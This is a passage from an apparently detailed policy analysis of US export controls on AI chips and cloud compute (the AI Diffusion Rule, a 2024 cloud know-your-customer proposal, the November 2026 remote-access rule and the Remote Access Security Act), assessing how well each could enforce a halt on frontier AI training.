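US companies' first complaint was about lost sales. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle lobbied hard against the rule, which Oracle called "the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry", according to the Carnegie Endowment. Oracle had planned to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia, which CSIS thought would probably take it over the 7 per cent limit. Malaysia had the most to lose of any country. Its data centre capacity was set to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. This growth made Malaysia a valuable market, but Chinese companies were also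 renting there on a large scale, which gave BIS a reason to limit the growth. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, expected to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity.

Many friendly governments resented being placed in the middle tier, which included 19 of NATO's 32 members, among them Poland and the Baltic states. The rule's defenders replied that it would affect few countries in practice, because more than three quarters of the world's AI data centre capacity was already in the top tier. CSIS rejected this defence, arguing that telling a country it was never likely to win is very different from forbidding it to try.

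Companies also warned that the rule would drive middle-tier countries to buy Chinese chips. US officials answered that China had none to spare. Huawei did not appear to have equipped any data centre outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies were still stockpiling and smuggling foreign ones for use at home. CSIS agreed that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, but it warned that middle-tier countries might later jointly develop a less advanced alternative to US technology, or turn to open models, which the weight controls did not cover and which Chinese developers were publishing in large numbers. The officials' reply was sound for 2025, but it depended on a Chinese chip shortage that might end before a long halt did.

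Even sympathetic readers found the rule complicated. It filled 41 pages of the Federal Register, and the Carnegie Endowment, which thought much of it conceptually sound, warned of licensing delays unless BIS administered it well. Officials considered case-by-case licensing worse. They had spent months negotiating chip licences for G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which had to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft before Washington would agree. Officials thought they could not repeat this for every country and deal, and BIS said that publishing three years of quotas would let companies plan.

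The rule had supporters in both parties. The House committee on competition with China urged the administration to issue it, and Amodei praised its approach in a newspaper article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. In April 2025, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) suggested a narrower version that would have kept limits similar to the caps on countries that might overtake the United States, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and made small purchases easy everywhere else.

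### From non-enforcement to removal

On 13 May 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The research company Kharon reported that BIS gave the rule's "burdensome" requirements as a reason for rescinding it. The same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips could violate US export controls.

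The rule's text stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Miller & Chevalier reported in *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) that it was still there in mid-2026. According to Pillsbury, another law firm, exporters had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Some parts of the rule repeated older BIS guidance, and Morrison Foerster notes that companies could not be sure whether these parts still applied. BIS settled one such question in May 2026 by confirming that Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries had needed licences all along.

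BIS sent the promised replacement to the White House for review as a final rule on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). An official summary had described the plan as a "more streamlined framework" for the secure use of US technology abroad.

The November 2026 rule finally removed the worldwide licence requirement, most of the licence exceptions and the control on model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the worldwide requirement with the narrower one for Malaysia and four other countries. BIS kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips and a licence exception for manufacturing. The exception allows companies to ship controlled chips to private firms that design, make or store them for customers outside the D:5 countries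 and Macau.

### What worldwide quotas would add to a halt

Country-specific controls leave gaps that companies can exploit. If Washington halted US training and restricted chip sales to Malaysia, investors could equip a data centre in India or Poland instead. A worldwide quota would limit sales there too, and BIS would not have to wait for a new destination to become a problem before acting.

The location rules would also make it harder for US developers to train abroad, but only to a point. A US company with a million H100-equivalents could keep half of them in allied countries, enough for a 90-day run of about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

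Another advantage is that the government would know from operators' regular reports where many of the world's chips were when a halt began. BIS also planned to limit most licences for these chips to one year and to the quantity on the purchase order, so the government could stop much of the supply by not issuing new licences.

BIS would have to freeze the growing quotas for authorised companies in a full stop, but could let them rise more slowly under a speed limit. It set the quotas to trail the frontier by about 12 months, assuming the frontier would keep moving. If US developers stopped and BIS left the schedule in place, the quotas would catch up with the largest US clusters in about a year.

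The weight control would have a similar defect, because its threshold depended on the best published model anywhere. If US developers stopped and a Chinese developer then published a model better than any American one, the threshold would rise to that model's level. Authorised operators in the Gulf could then train closed models of the same capability without asking BIS. A halt would need a limit tied to the level where US developers stopped.

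Quotas would also do little about China directly, because exports to China already faced a presumption of denial. But they would leave fewer chips in middle-tier countries for smugglers to divert, which CSIS considered one of the rule's purposes.

The largest gap is that the rule let companies in top-tier countries such as France, Britain and Japan train frontier models at home without limit. A government using quotas to enforce a halt would have to extend them to these allies or persuade the allies to stop as well. The top tier also included Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose cooperation the United States needs to control chips anywhere else.

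## Know-your-customer duties for cloud providers

A foreign developer that could not buy chips during a US halt might rent them, perhaps from American companies with spare processors. To refuse such a customer, a regulator has to know who is renting enough compute to train a frontier model. A cloud company can see how much each account uses but may not know who is behind it, and the government usually knows neither. Know-your-customer (KYC) duties would require cloud providers to verify their customers' identities, keep records and report certain uses. BIS points out that companies in other industries already have similar duties, which help them detect fraud and support for terrorism.

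No US rule imposes know-your-customer duties on cloud providers in general. The most detailed attempt is a rule BIS proposed in January 2024, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). It began as a measure against hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators can identify them. The requirement to report AI training came later.

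### Whom providers would have to identify

The proposal covers infrastructure as a service, which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. Any US person who offers this is a provider, including a company that only resells another's capacity. US persons include companies organised under US law, their foreign branches and anyone located in the United States. Foreign subsidiaries of US providers are not themselves US providers, so a data centre that an American cloud company owns through an Irish subsidiary could fall outside the rule.

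A foreign reseller is a foreign person or company that rents out capacity from its account with a US provider. US providers could do business only with resellers that ran identity checks to the same standard.

Each provider would write a customer identification programme, a set of procedures for finding out who its customers are. The provider would first establish whether the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who has substantial control over the customer or owns at least 25 per cent of it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the provider would have no further duties for that account.

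The provider would collect everyone else's names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers and means and source of payment, including the card number or cryptocurrency wallet. It would also record the IP address, date and time whenever someone accessed or administered the account. It could verify identities through documents, other methods or both, as long as it reached a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. Its procedures would have to state when it would refuse, restrict or close an account if it could not form that belief.

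### Reports on foreign training runs

A provider would have to report any transaction with a foreign person that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The duty would apply once the provider had "knowledge" of the transaction, which includes being aware that it is highly likely and choosing not to look. It would also cover less obvious arrangements, such as a US cloud company investing in a foreign developer and paying partly in computing credits, if the company had reason to believe the developer would use the credits to train such a model.

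The report would name the customer and its ultimate owner, estimate the number of operations in the run, and give the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. It would also describe how the developer protected its model weights and list any thefts or leaks of them in the past four years.

BIS left the size threshold for reportable models to later rules. Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order behind this part of the proposal, had set a provisional threshold that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in a single data centre with a peak speed of at least 10^20 operations per second. About 100,000 H100s reach that speed at 16-bit precision.

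| Duty in the 2024 proposal | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Provider reports a foreign training run | 15 days from the transaction, or from learning of it |
| Provider passes on a reseller's report | 30 days from the transaction |
| Provider answers follow-up questions | 15 days |
| Provider hands over a reseller's identification programme | 10 days from the request |
| Provider drops a reseller that has not fixed known failings | 30 days |
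| Provider carries out a special measure | 180 days |
| Provider keeps identity records | 2 years after the account closes or was last used |

Training with 10^26 FLOP would take 29 days on 100,000 H100s. If it began the day the parties signed the contract, a direct report could reach the government halfway through the run, and a reseller's report could arrive after the run had finished. A halt would require providers to report before training started and wait for permission.

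### Barring a customer or a country

The proposal included two "special measures" that would let the Secretary of Commerce prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a particular foreign person, or for everyone in a particular foreign country. The Secretary would first consult other departments, including State, Defense and Justice, and weigh the harm to US providers and legitimate business. A measure would last up to a year, and the Secretary could extend it. The proposal gave Commerce no power to stop a training run simply because of its size.

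The Secretary could act only on reasonable grounds to believe that the person was using US cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or that a significant number of people in the country were doing so. A foreign company that trained a frontier model but did not engage in malicious cyber activity would not meet this test.

The delay would also be a problem. The draft rule gives providers at least 180 days before a measure takes effect, although BIS wrote in its explanation of the proposal that the period would be 30 days. In 180 days, a customer with 100,000 H100s could perform about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. If a halt lasted six months, a ban announced on the first day would take effect at about the time US developers resumed training.

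### Two executive orders, one of them revoked

The proposal had two legal bases. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on 19 January 2021, directed Commerce to require identity checks on foreign customers and authorised the special measures. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, added the reports on training runs and the duties concerning foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions after declaring a national emergency. In his report to Congress, published as *House Document 118-75*, Biden tied the 2023 additions to the existing emergency over malicious cyber activity.

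Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, ending the instruction to require training reports. Days later, he issued a new order telling his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the 2023 order (Federal Register, 2025). The 2021 order still supports identity checks on providers' direct customers and the special measures, and Trump has told Congress that the emergency "remains in effect" (U.S. House of Representatives, *House Document 119-28*). A president could probably restore the training reports with a new order, without waiting for Congress.

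The rule never became final. The Biden administration took comments on the proposal but did not complete it, according to ARI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025. Commerce does not appear to have withdrawn it either. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exports Trade Remedy Proceedings Among Rules on DOC Docket* lists two withdrawn export control proposals, neither of them the cloud rule. As of December 2026, the proposal seems to be formally pending but inactive, and no provider has to follow it.

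Some cloud providers already have to consider who their customers are. According to Kharon, BIS warned in May 2025 that supplying chips or cloud services to train models for Chinese-headquartered companies may require a licence if the supplier knows of a link to military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But the warning included no instructions to collect particular information or send any of it to the government.

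### Customer checks as a condition of H200 licences

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security imposed KYC duties through chip licences instead. Chinese buyers of H200 chips must check their customers to keep out military and intelligence users, companies on the Entity List, and anyone working on missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A buyer that rents out its chips must also deny these users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

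The seller's list of intended remote users must include companies anywhere in the world whose ultimate parent is in China or one of the six other listed countries. An application without the required certifications goes back to a presumption of denial. BIS can check the information by any method it considers appropriate, but checking who uses a data centre in China would be hard without the Chinese government's cooperation.

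These duties apply to operators on Chinese territory, whereas the 2024 proposal would have covered only those reselling US cloud services. They are also much less specific than the proposal's. The January rule does not define adequate verification, and it does not require regular updates to the list of users or reports of large training runs. Customer checks also do not help when the chip buyer is the frontier developer, because a Chinese internet company that trains a model on its own H200s has no customer to identify.

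### Recognising a training run without reading customer data

Researchers had proposed KYC duties for AI compute before Commerce drafted its rule. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggested applying these duties only above a compute threshold, which the government would adjust as the technology changed. They argued that controls on renting compute could be more precise than controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much each customer gets.

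*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, proposes four roles for providers: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules against violators. The Commerce proposal mostly covered record keeping, but a halt would depend on verification and enforcement.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can estimate how much compute a job has used, and whether it is training, largely from information they already have. Billing records are enough to set an upper limit on the compute, because they list how many chips the customer rented and for how long. For example, an account with 1,000 H100s could perform at most about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, even with every chip running at full speed, so the provider could rule out a run of 10^26 FLOP in that time without knowing anything about the customer's software.

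Cloud providers need to look more closely at larger accounts. In a conventional training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks and constantly exchange data. Running a finished model for users involves many separate requests, and the workload rises and falls with demand. A provider can observe these patterns in network traffic and power use without opening the customer's files.

Training has become harder to distinguish from ordinary use as developers have used more reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many trial answers and learns from the ones that score well. Much of the computing goes into producing the answers, so it can look like ordinary use. A customer could also disguise a training run by adding unnecessary traffic or mixing it with other work, though this would slow the run somewhat.

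Under a full halt, a provider could treat any very large job as suspect until the customer proved otherwise. A speed limit on AI development would be harder to enforce this way, because the regulator might need to know how capable a model was, or whether a developer had used its newest model to help build the next one. Billing records don't show either of these.

### Shell companies, resellers and split workloads

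A foreign developer could rent computing power through a company that hides its ownership. If five people each owned 20 per cent of the company, none of them would reach the 25 per cent ownership threshold, and the provider would have to work out who controlled it. The 2024 proposal also did not require providers to record where a customer's ultimate parent had its headquarters, which is the test the chip controls use. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent might therefore appear in the records as Singaporean. An American front company would be even more useful to the developer, because the identity checks stop once the provider concludes that everyone involved is a US person. The duty to report training covers deals made on behalf of a foreign person, but only if the provider knows or has reason to know about the foreign developer.

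The size of a frontier run makes this kind of deception difficult. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed, which would cost $140 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. A new company with no products and $140 million to spend on chips should attract attention if someone has a duty to ask where the money came from.

When a customer buys compute through a reseller, the cloud provider sees only the reseller's total use, which may come from hundreds of small customers or one large one. Under the proposal, the reseller would identify its customers and report their training runs, but a reseller abroad has less reason to fear US penalties than an American provider does. The main sanction would be cutting off the reseller's supply of US compute, which might come too late.

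Splitting a training run between providers is probably the easiest way around a reporting threshold. A developer could train for ten days with one provider, copy the unfinished model and continue with another. Barnett estimates that the weights of a top open model take up about one terabyte, so moving the model would probably not be a serious obstacle, although a full training checkpoint is several times larger. If four providers each supplied a quarter of a 10^26 FLOP run, each would see only 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. A provider that knew about the whole plan would have to report it, but the customer would have no reason to tell them.

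To catch this, the government would have to add up each customer's use across all providers. The proposal would not have let it do that routinely, because providers would have kept the identity records and told Commerce only about reportable runs. A halt would need a central register with a much lower reporting threshold, and the register would work only if providers could trace different accounts to the same owner.

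### Privacy and cost

The information collected under the proposal would reveal a good deal about ordinary customers, including when and where they worked. The rule would apply to someone abroad renting a small web server as well as to a company renting a supercomputer. Some commenters on an earlier outline worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. BIS replied that the law either did not protect the information or allowed its collection under an exemption. It also dropped the idea of collecting national identity numbers and proposed that only people who needed the records should have access to them.

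For a halt, a compute threshold would answer much of this objection. If KYC duties began at 1,000 H100-equivalents, almost all cloud customers would be exempt. The threshold would have to apply to a customer's combined use across all accounts, so providers would still need some basic information about smaller customers who might be splitting their use.

BIS estimated the rule's annualised cost to US companies at between about $271,000 and $171.7 million. The low figure is based on 25 affected providers. The high one adds all 1,812 US telecommunications resellers, most of which probably do not rent out servers. BIS expected a provider to need about 20 minutes to identify a customer and another 20 to report a training run. Even several weeks spent properly investigating a frontier customer would cost little compared with a $140 million contract.

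i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from a trade group for companies that run the internet's infrastructure, asked for providers to be able to rely on customers' own statements about their AI models. That would save providers from having to investigate, and a false statement could later be evidence against the customer. During a halt, however, it would leave the decision on whether to report a run with the person who most wanted to hide it. Providers would at least need to compare the statement with the customer's actual use.

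Critics also doubted that identity checks would work. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, supported the aim of stopping foreign hackers but argued that the proposed measures were too flawed to be effective. Others pointed out that skilled hackers know how to avoid verification. That objection is stronger against the rule's original purpose than against its use in a halt, because a hacker may need only one cheap server for a few days, while a frontier developer needs tens of thousands of chips for weeks and cannot easily abandon them for a new account.

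### Providers outside US jurisdiction

Customers who dislike the checks may move to foreign cloud companies, as several critics of the special measures warned. US providers would lose business, and during a halt the largest training runs might move to places where the US government could not see them. The 2024 proposal would not cover a French or Emirati company renting out its own chips in its own country, and its exemption for foreign subsidiaries would let even American cloud companies serve some customers without the checks.

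The US government can regulate foreign operators through the chips they buy, as it did with the H200 licences. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule also applies worldwide and requires licences for chips used to serve Chinese-headquartered customers remotely, but only if the supplier has "knowledge" of that use. This gives sellers and data centres a reason to ask about Chinese customers. But a French cloud company with no Chinese customers would not have to tell the US government who was training models on its chips.

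## Licensing remote access to chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that US rules kept from buying Nvidia's B200 could usually rent the chip from a data centre in Malaysia, Japan or the United States, and neither side needed a US licence. If the United States had halted its own developers in the summer of 2026 and refused every chip sale to China, Chinese developers could have kept training on rented American chips. On 19 November 2026, BIS began requiring licences for many of the chips that foreign data centres use to serve Chinese customers.

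### Why renting was not an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, lets the president control exports, re-exports (from one foreign country to another), and in-country transfers (changes of user or use within a foreign country). When someone in Beijing runs a job on a chip in Malaysia, the chip does not move. The law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) that the EAR therefore generally did not cover remote access unless a controlled item also changed hands.

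BIS took this view long before it controlled AI chips. In January 2009, it advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses that power to create controlled technology and sends it abroad. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes two later opinions. In 2011, BIS told cloud providers that they did not need export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In 2014, it decided that letting people use software in the cloud is not an export of the software, provided they do not download it. The opinions answered narrow questions, and BIS never meant them as a full set of rules for cloud computing. Under them, however, Chinese companies could still rent access to the chips after BIS restricted their sale in 2022.

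Chinese companies have openly rented chips abroad on a large scale. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud, as The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* reports. Each B200 has about 2.3 times the computing power of an H100, so the ByteDance cluster would match roughly 82,000 H100s. Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing power in South East Asia's new data centres under contracts of five to seven years, longer than many proposed halts.

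### How much compute Chinese companies rent

The usual estimate is that Chinese companies rent about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which adds about 60 per cent to their compute. The think tank IAPS uses both figures in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on a bill that would regulate cloud access, and took them from a blog post by Cassia King.

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, added up the rentals that journalists had uncovered and got 670,000 H100-equivalents. This is a lower bound on what China rents, though King thinks the true number is probably close to it if the press reports are accurate. For an upper bound, King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 to 2025. King then subtracted about 4 million sold to China and to companies that do not rent out chips, about 5 million used by US frontier developers,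 and some smaller amounts, which left 9 million that anyone could rent. The range is wide because cloud companies do not publish their Chinese customers' use and, as far as King knows, do not report it to the US government.

The 60 per cent depends on how much compute China has without renting, which King's figures imply is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total at about 2.8 million by working out how much its AI industry needs, and a separate count of chip supply gave nearly the same result. Renting 670,000 H100-equivalents would add 24 per cent to that total, or 31 per cent if the 2.8 million already includes them. Smuggled chips may explain part of the difference between the 1.1 million and the 2.8 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts these at 660,000 H100-equivalents, or about a third of China's compute.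 That number is close to King's 670,000 only by coincidence, since it counts chips inside China and King's counts chips abroad.

Even the smaller percentages would matter in a halt. A Chinese developer with remote access to a tenth of the 670,000 chips could perform about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, without any Chinese company importing a chip, if the chips ran at 35 per cent of their peak speed.

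### A Japanese order under the November 2026 rule

Suppose a Japanese cloud company orders 15,000 B200s to serve a Chinese internet company, as in the Tencent deal. The buyer has no Chinese parent, and Japan is not one of the five countries for which BIS now requires a licence because of diversion risk. The seller would not have needed a licence before 19 November, but it now needs one under a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24.

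The section applies if, at the time of the sale, the seller has "knowledge" that a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country. As in the 2024 cloud proposal, a seller cannot protect itself by choosing not to find out. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The sale would still need a licence if access were indirect, for example if the Japanese company rented the chips to a Singaporean reseller that it knew was supplying a Chinese developer.

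"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. The Japanese order comes to 15,000 × 36,000 = 540 million TPP, 45 times the threshold. The section covers the chips in 3A090 and the computers in 4A090, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The H20 is too slow to be covered by 3A090, so an operator could apparently fill a data centre with H20s for Chinese customers without a licence. The chips would be much more useful to those customers for running models than for training them.

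An operator cannot avoid the threshold just by splitting its chips between buildings, because BIS adds together the computing power of linked data centres. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole. The law firm suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the chips that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

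It is less clear whether BIS counts each Chinese customer separately. Its explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", but Morrison Foerster describes a combined total for companies from the listed countries. On the first reading, one data centre could serve ten unrelated Chinese companies with almost 12,000,000 TPP each, while on the second, all ten would have to share that amount. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on both the threshold and the method of adding sites together.

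The duty continues after delivery. If the Japanese company bought its chips to serve local customers and later used them to serve a Chinese customer, it would need a licence before exceeding the threshold. The same applies to anyone who acquires the chips second-hand. BIS can require this because the EAR treat a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer.

Putting the chips inside a foreign product does not avoid the restriction either. Foreign goods containing only a small share of controlled US parts normally fall outside the EAR under the *de minimis* rule, but Section 744.24 has no such exemption. A B200 inside a Japanese-made server is still covered, however little of the server's value it represents.

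BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption of denial. It might therefore grant the seller a licence, though it would almost certainly refuse one for shipping the same chips to China itself. To support a halt, a government would have to replace case-by-case review with a policy of refusal, at least for customers capable of frontier training.

### Ninety days for existing customers

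Data centres that already provided more than 12,000,000 TPP to Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Operators that continue without a licence may "face future export restrictions".

BIS chose an unusual penalty, probably because its authority over these operators is weaker. They already have their chips, and if they keep serving the same customers, no chips are exported or put to a new use. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of past deployments contestable. But BIS can refuse to let an operator buy more US chips, which is a serious threat to a growing cloud company.

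The threat of losing access to new chips would be weaker in a halt. If Washington stopped chip sales to most of the world, a Malaysian operator would have little to lose by keeping its Chinese customers, and one with a seven-year contract might choose to keep collecting rent.

A large cluster could also do a great deal of computation in ninety days. At 35 per cent of peak speed, ByteDance's planned 36,000 B200s could perform about 2.2 × 10^26 FLOP before the deadline, more than twice the threshold in the revoked 2023 executive order. A government that expected to halt US training would need to end foreign rentals first or make the grace period much shorter.

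### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products, posts or videos each person sees. BIS exempts these systems on the grounds that they "do not pose the same national security threat". Without the exception, TikTok and Chinese online retailers might have needed US permission to run their ordinary services abroad.

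Chips used to recommend videos can also train language models, so an operator relying on the exception has to know what its customer is running. A customer could run a recommender during the day and something else at night. Traffic patterns may reveal a large training run, but recommender systems also need training, which makes it harder to tell what kind of model is being trained.

The exception would partly defeat the control unless the halt limited the total compute a Chinese developer could rent, even for harmless purposes. If ByteDance moved its recommender systems to rented chips in Malaysia, for example, it could train frontier models on the chips in China that those systems had been using.

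### What a customer could do below the threshold

At 15,824 TPP for each H100, the threshold corresponds to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

If the chips ran at 35 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, they could perform:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a fiftieth of the compute in a 10^26 FLOP run. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of peak performance, the total would be 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and training with 8-bit numbers could in principle double it. With B200s, the customer would reach the threshold at 333 chips. The 2,048 H800s on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model have about 2.7 times the permitted processing power, so a cluster like that would now need a licence.

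A single site below the threshold would take about 12 years to perform 10^26 FLOP, so it would be almost useless for training a new frontier model. Moving an unfinished model between small sites would not shorten this, because only one site would be working at a time.

A customer might instead rent 50 unlinked sites from different operators. Together they would have about 37,900 H100s, enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days if the customer could use them all to train one model. Conventional training needs very fast connections between chips, which separate sites lack. Researchers have developed methods that let distant clusters exchange results only occasionally, though training is less efficient. BIS might consider sites used this way to be linked, because they would be working as one system. But each operator would see only a customer renting 758 H100s, and an operator with no reason to suspect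 the other 49 rentals would lack the "knowledge" that triggers the licence requirement.

Separate sites are better suited to work that divides easily and doesn't require constant communication between them. One site could test a new training method while others generated training data or ran finished models for the public. In reinforcement learning, many sites could produce trial answers that a central cluster in China would use to train the model. All of this would free chips in China for the main training run.

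The number of sites is the main obstacle. Chinese companies would need nearly 900 sites to replace the 670,000 H100-equivalents they are thought to rent, and ByteDance would need 108 for the capacity it planned in Malaysia alone. A developer could probably arrange a few dozen small rentals, but several hundred would be expensive to manage and hard to hide. The fixed threshold is also more useful in a long halt than the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas, which would have grown each year.

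### Licensing the chip instead of the service

BIS attached the licence requirement to the export or transfer of the chip, over which its authority is well established, and made intended rental a reason for requiring a licence. It chose this approach because requiring a licence for the rental itself would have contradicted its own advisory opinions and, according to some lawmakers, exceeded its powers. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsors a bill to change the law, says BIS "has no authority to require a license" for remote access. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old position but does not entirely overturn it.

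The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to a BIS press release (2026). *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

The biggest doubt is whether the rule covers data centres on US soil. BIS says it covers data centres "wherever located", but the requirement applies only to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. When Nvidia delivers chips from a US warehouse to a data centre in Texas, it does none of these, even if the data centre's only customer is in Shanghai. The press release describes the target as data centres "in third countries". In December 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis still considered it legal for Chinese companies to build data centres in the United States and use them from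 abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

In a halt, this gap could be larger than the one BIS has closed. By King's figures, US frontier developers use about 5 million H100-equivalents at cloud companies. A full stop would make the chips they had used for training available for other uses. Renting 13 per cent of the 5 million to Chinese developers would double the amount that Chinese companies are thought to rent now. The AI Futures Project's plan would use many of these chips to run existing models, but the halt law itself would have to prohibit renting out the rest. The problem would be smaller under a speed limit, because US developers would keep most of their chips for training.

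The rule also does not cover anyone headquartered outside the D:5 countries and Macau, so a French developer could rent chips in Japan as freely as it can buy them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, which Congress has been considering, would address this more directly by adding remote access to the activities that the Export Control Reform Act lets the president control and license. BIS could then regulate the rental of a chip even if the chip never moved and its use never changed, which would settle whether the agency's authority covers data centres on US soil.

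The House and Senate texts differ in ways that would matter for a halt.

| | House text (H.R. 2683) | Senate text (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose access BIS could control | Any foreign person's | That of governments, companies and people under the jurisdiction of China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea, and of companies with headquarters there |
| Items covered | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the control list |
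| Services covered | Access over any network, apparently including finished software | Rented infrastructure only |
| Risks named | Serious risks to national security or foreign policy, as determined by the Secretary of Commerce | Includes training AI models that could help make weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks or abusive surveillance |

The House text would let BIS stop a French or Emirati developer from renting US chips anywhere if the Secretary found a serious risk, but the Senate text would not. A US government trying to extend a halt beyond its rivals would need the House's definition.

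The Senate text also leaves out some cloud services. IAPS points out that it would apply when a Chinese company rents bare processors and installs its own software, but not when the company trains the same model on a managed platform, where the cloud provider supplies the tools. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms to the text.

The House text appears to go further and cover software used online, so BIS could restrict access to American AI models as well as to chips. During a halt, this could help limit distillation from US models. IAPS warns that such a broad power could also affect ordinary software and wants Congress to set clear limits on it. It is also uncertain whether present law covers online access to models. The Secretary of Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals. Anthropic shut off access to the models,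 but IAPS doubts that existing law covers people who use a model online without receiving its weights.

Neither text would restrict anyone until BIS decided which chips, customers and services needed a licence and wrote rules accordingly. If Congress passed the bill only after a halt began, Chinese developers could use the time BIS spent drafting rules to finish their training runs. Passing it earlier would let BIS prepare a rule before the halt.

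The House passed its text on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It had approved an earlier version in September 2024, but that bill stalled in the Senate. McCormick and the Democrat Ron Wyden introduced the Senate text in December 2025, and it went to the Banking Committee. In July 2026, Freshfields thought the bill had a meaningful chance of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill. It had not become law by early December, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among the legislation "on the way". The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the bill has not passed by then, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

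### The first weeks of the rule

Companies reacted to the November rule long before the 90 days were up. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to a Korean press report that Nanos and colleagues cite. Dell and Supermicro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order. These stoppages may have had more to do with the new licence requirement for the four countries than with the limits on remote access, since they also affected buyers with no Chinese customers.

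Other effects are easier to trace to section 744.24. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks have suspended loans for related projects. Malaysia is especially exposed; Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026) reports that it attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) identifies projects that depend on Chinese demand as the most vulnerable, in an industry that already faced doubts about financing and returns.

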